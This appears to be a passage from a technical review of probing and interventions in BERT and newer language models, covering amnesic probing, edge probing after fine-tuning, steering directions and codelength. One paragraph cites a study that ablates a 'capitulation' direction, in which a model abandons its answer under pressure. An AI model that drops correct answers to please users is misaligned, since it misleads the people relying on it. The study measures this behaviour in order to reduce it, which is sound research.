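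Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. They report a rank correlation of 8.5, but a rank correlation must lie between −1 and 1. Recalculating it from their table gives −0.09, which is consistent with their p-value of 0.87. With only six properties, however, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this result is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

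The result also depends on how the probes are scored. The entity probe has the highest accuracy mainly because 86 per cent of the words have the same label. Subtracting the share of the most common label from each accuracy raises the correlation to 0.77. Ranking the six properties by damage also gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, so the damage partly reflects how much of the vector the method deleted.

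The layer where a property is easiest to extract may also differ from the layer where removing it does the most damage. When words were hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech tags did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could extract the tags accurately only towards the last layers. When words were visible, probes were over 80 per cent accurate at every layer, but the damage peaked at 41 points at layer 11. This fits poorly with the idea of a pipeline in which BERT processes parts of speech early.

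Small effects in early layers are hard to interpret because later layers can rebuild what the method removed. When the input words were visible, part-of-speech probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points after removal from any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after removal from higher layers. BERT may therefore use a property in an early layer and still predict words well after its removal, because it can recompute the property from the rest of the sentence.

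### How much other information removal destroys

Removing 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors leaves very little information of any kind. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model, its accuracy with visible words recovered to at least 92.7 per cent for every other property, but only to 73.8 per cent for dependencies.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also removes one direction per label here, and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. Each cell gives word prediction accuracy after removing the property and after removing the same number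 of random directions instead. Without removal, accuracy is 94.1.

| Method | Dependencies | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for dependencies and fine tags, so those two runs provide no evidence that BERT uses either property. The newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, do provide evidence, because removing random directions with them does almost no damage. But the effect they show is much smaller, with the removal of dependencies lowering performance by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP.

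Mean projection and LEACE both reduce a dependency probe's accuracy to 14.3 per cent, but one damages word prediction twice as much as the other. The size of the damage therefore doesn't measure how much BERT relies on dependencies. The experiment supports only the more modest claim that removing this information hurts word prediction more than removing random directions does.

Even a precise method may remove more than the intended property. In the original experiment with hidden words, removing coarse tags cut accuracy on determiners from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. English has few determiners, so knowing that a hidden word is a determiner leaves few candidates for it. All three methods also leave nonlinear information in place, which later layers may be able to use. The model may therefore still use a property even if removing it does not harm performance.

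### Edge probing before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, so researchers can check whether edge probing scores change with it. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base separately on MNLI, on SQuAD (a dataset of questions about short passages) and on dependency parsing.

Most edge probing scores barely changed after fine-tuning. The largest drop was 2.9 F1 points, for semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD, and the largest rise was 4.4, for constituents after fine-tuning on parsing. By comparison, scores were 6 to 24 points lower when the probe received only BERT's context-free vectors. Earlier studies had found that models fine-tuned on such tasks often rely on shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share. Merchant and colleagues infer that the linguistic information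 remains available even if the model doesn't use it in its answers.

The stability is less surprising given that fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD mainly changed the top layers. The main probes could use a mixture of all layers, including lower ones that had hardly changed.

In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) used the output of the top layer joined to that of the first layer. They fine-tuned BERT on a version of SQuAD in which they had replaced the answers with random noun phrases.

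| Training | Question answering, F1 | Semantic roles | Coreference | Part of speech | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 81.1 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| SQuAD | 81.9 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| SQuAD, random answers | 7.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 86.8 |

The sabotaged model was almost useless at answering questions, but its coreference probing score was only 2.3 points below the working model's. Someone who saw only the probing scores would not know how differently the two models behave.

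The researchers then used Quoref, a dataset whose questions are meant to require coreference. A fully fine-tuned model reached 69.5 F1, while a model with BERT frozen and only the small answering layer trained reached 10.2. The coreference probe scored 83.1 on the fine-tuned BERT and 81.7 on the frozen one, a difference within the spread between runs.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues believe that fine-tuning did improve BERT's encoding of coreference and that biases in the probing data hid the improvement. Their best fine-tuned model scored 13.3 points higher than the original BERT on the positive pairs, which are a minority of the test set, and 1.2 points lower on the negative pairs. Part of that shift might come from the probe labeling more pairs as positive.

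A simpler explanation for the gap on Quoref is also possible. The frozen BERT may already contain the coreference information, but the small layer on top can't turn it into answers. Fine-tuning would then teach the model to use that information, and the probing score would not be expected to rise much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper states that codelengths would probably not have changed its findings, but it reports none.

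### Reasons to probe first

Probing is still worthwhile because it takes little compute. One pass over a corpus yields vectors for every layer, and a researcher can reuse them for any number of properties. An intervention needs a new run of the model for each property, layer and strength. Amnesic probing also begins with an ordinary probe, because it can only remove a property that a probe can find. Ravichander and colleagues point out that for someone who wants to feed the vectors into another system, the information in them matters regardless of how it got there.

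Probes can also narrow the search for places to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes that used the whole vector were at least 99.9 per cent accurate in both models. In Chameleon they were perfect at every layer, so they did not help locate where to intervene. A probe limited to a single direction was more informative. It was also perfect at Chameleon's layer 5, and changing the activations along that direction worked. In BAGEL it reached 72.9 per cent, clearly above chance, but no intervention had a selective effect.

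Ablating a direction may be more likely to change a model's behaviour when the direction has a higher probe score. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablating directions associated with capitulation, in which a model gives up its answer. Ablating directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although the lower score was statistically significant. Ablating a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced the number of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest that statistical significance alone is not enough for choosing where to intervene.

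### Probes and interventions in current models

Most recent interventions steer a model by changing its activations in a chosen direction while it runs, instead of deleting information. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example to edge probing. It studied tense (past, present or future) and aspect (such as "drives" versus "is driving") in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Linear probes reached an F1 of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect in both models.

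They then computed a direction for each tense and aspect from the average activations and their spread, and added it to one layer's activations at every generation step. When the models were free to write any sentence, this steering produced the desired tense without garbling the text in 94 per cent of cases for Llama and 96 per cent for Qwen. For aspect, it succeeded in 66 per cent of cases for Llama and 51 per cent for Qwen. Tense and aspect had almost equal probe scores, yet their steering success rates differed by 28 points in Llama and 45 in Qwen. On tasks where the model had to copy or transform a given sentence, the success rate for aspect fell as low as 18 per cent.

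These are the best results from a search over layers and steering strengths. The researchers also judged success by applying the same probes to the model's output, so an error in the probes could affect both halves of the comparison. Measuring the model's word choices directly is a more independent test. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes sentence pairs suited to this, such as "The parents near the cars", which needs "were", and "The parent near the cars", which needs "was".

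Steering also changed the content of the output, not just its grammar. Llama described a sunset over the ocean when asked for any sentence, but produced a statement by a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present tense.

#### Different directions for reading and steering

A probe's direction can be a poor choice for steering even when the model uses the property. Suppose two classes differ on average by 2 along one axis and by 1 along another, while the variance within each class is 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives the direction (0.5, 4), mostly along the second axis because that axis is less noisy. But the average difference between the classes is (2, 1), mostly along the first axis.

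Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to probing, while a large one gives almost exactly Δμ. They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could appear more effective just because it disturbed the model more.

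The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while probes along Δμ reached only 0.60 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. But for truthfulness, the best probe direction steered the models only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as Δμ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ, but directions even closer to Δμ did better. The best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

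In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) broke down a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. The features that mattered to the probe overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that mattered to the model's behaviour. Deleting shared features changed up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random features. A probe can rely partly on features the model uses and partly on others.

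#### A weak probe with a strong intervention

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) seem to have found the opposite case, in which a probe fails to extract information that the model can use. They copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict from each activation whether its copy led to the correct answer. On a task about judging causes, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Yet directions built from the same activations raised the model's accuracy from 56 to 86 per cent.

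The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the probe had to find one direction that worked for the whole task, while the intervention used a separate direction for each question. When the researchers averaged the directions within each task, Qwen's mean accuracy over all 25 tasks was 50 per cent, slightly below the 52 per cent it reached without intervention. Finding the separate directions also required knowing which activations led to the correct answer, so some of them may simply have pointed to that answer. Still, the case shows that a failed linear probe doesn't rule out a strong causal effect.

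### Whether codelength predicts use better than accuracy

No published study appears to have tested whether codelength predicts the effect of an intervention better than accuracy does. The nearest evidence concerns which features a model learns to use during fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) found in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a fine-tuned model's reliance on a feature is predicted by how extractable the feature was after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for using it. A model can therefore use an easily extracted shortcut instead of a more reliable feature that is harder to extract.

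Other work links codelength more directly to the features a model uses. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of document retrieval models, measures extractability by compression, which it describes as predictive of shortcuts. It also cites a finding that the extractability of gender predicts gender bias in coreference and in classifying biographies. On image data, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses description length to predict which feature a network will rely on as its training set grows. These results make it plausible that codelength helps predict future use, but none of the studies removes a feature from a trained language model and compares how well codelength and accuracy predict the damage.

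*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* combines the online code with LEACE in a time series model, and the same combination would work for a language model. A researcher could measure accuracy and codelength for several dozen properties at every layer, remove each property with LEACE, and subtract the damage caused by removing random directions. The researcher could then check whether accuracy or codelength better predicts how the properties rank by remaining damage. The probes should be linear, because LEACE removes only linear information and a nonlinear probe could get a short codelength from information that LEACE leaves behind.
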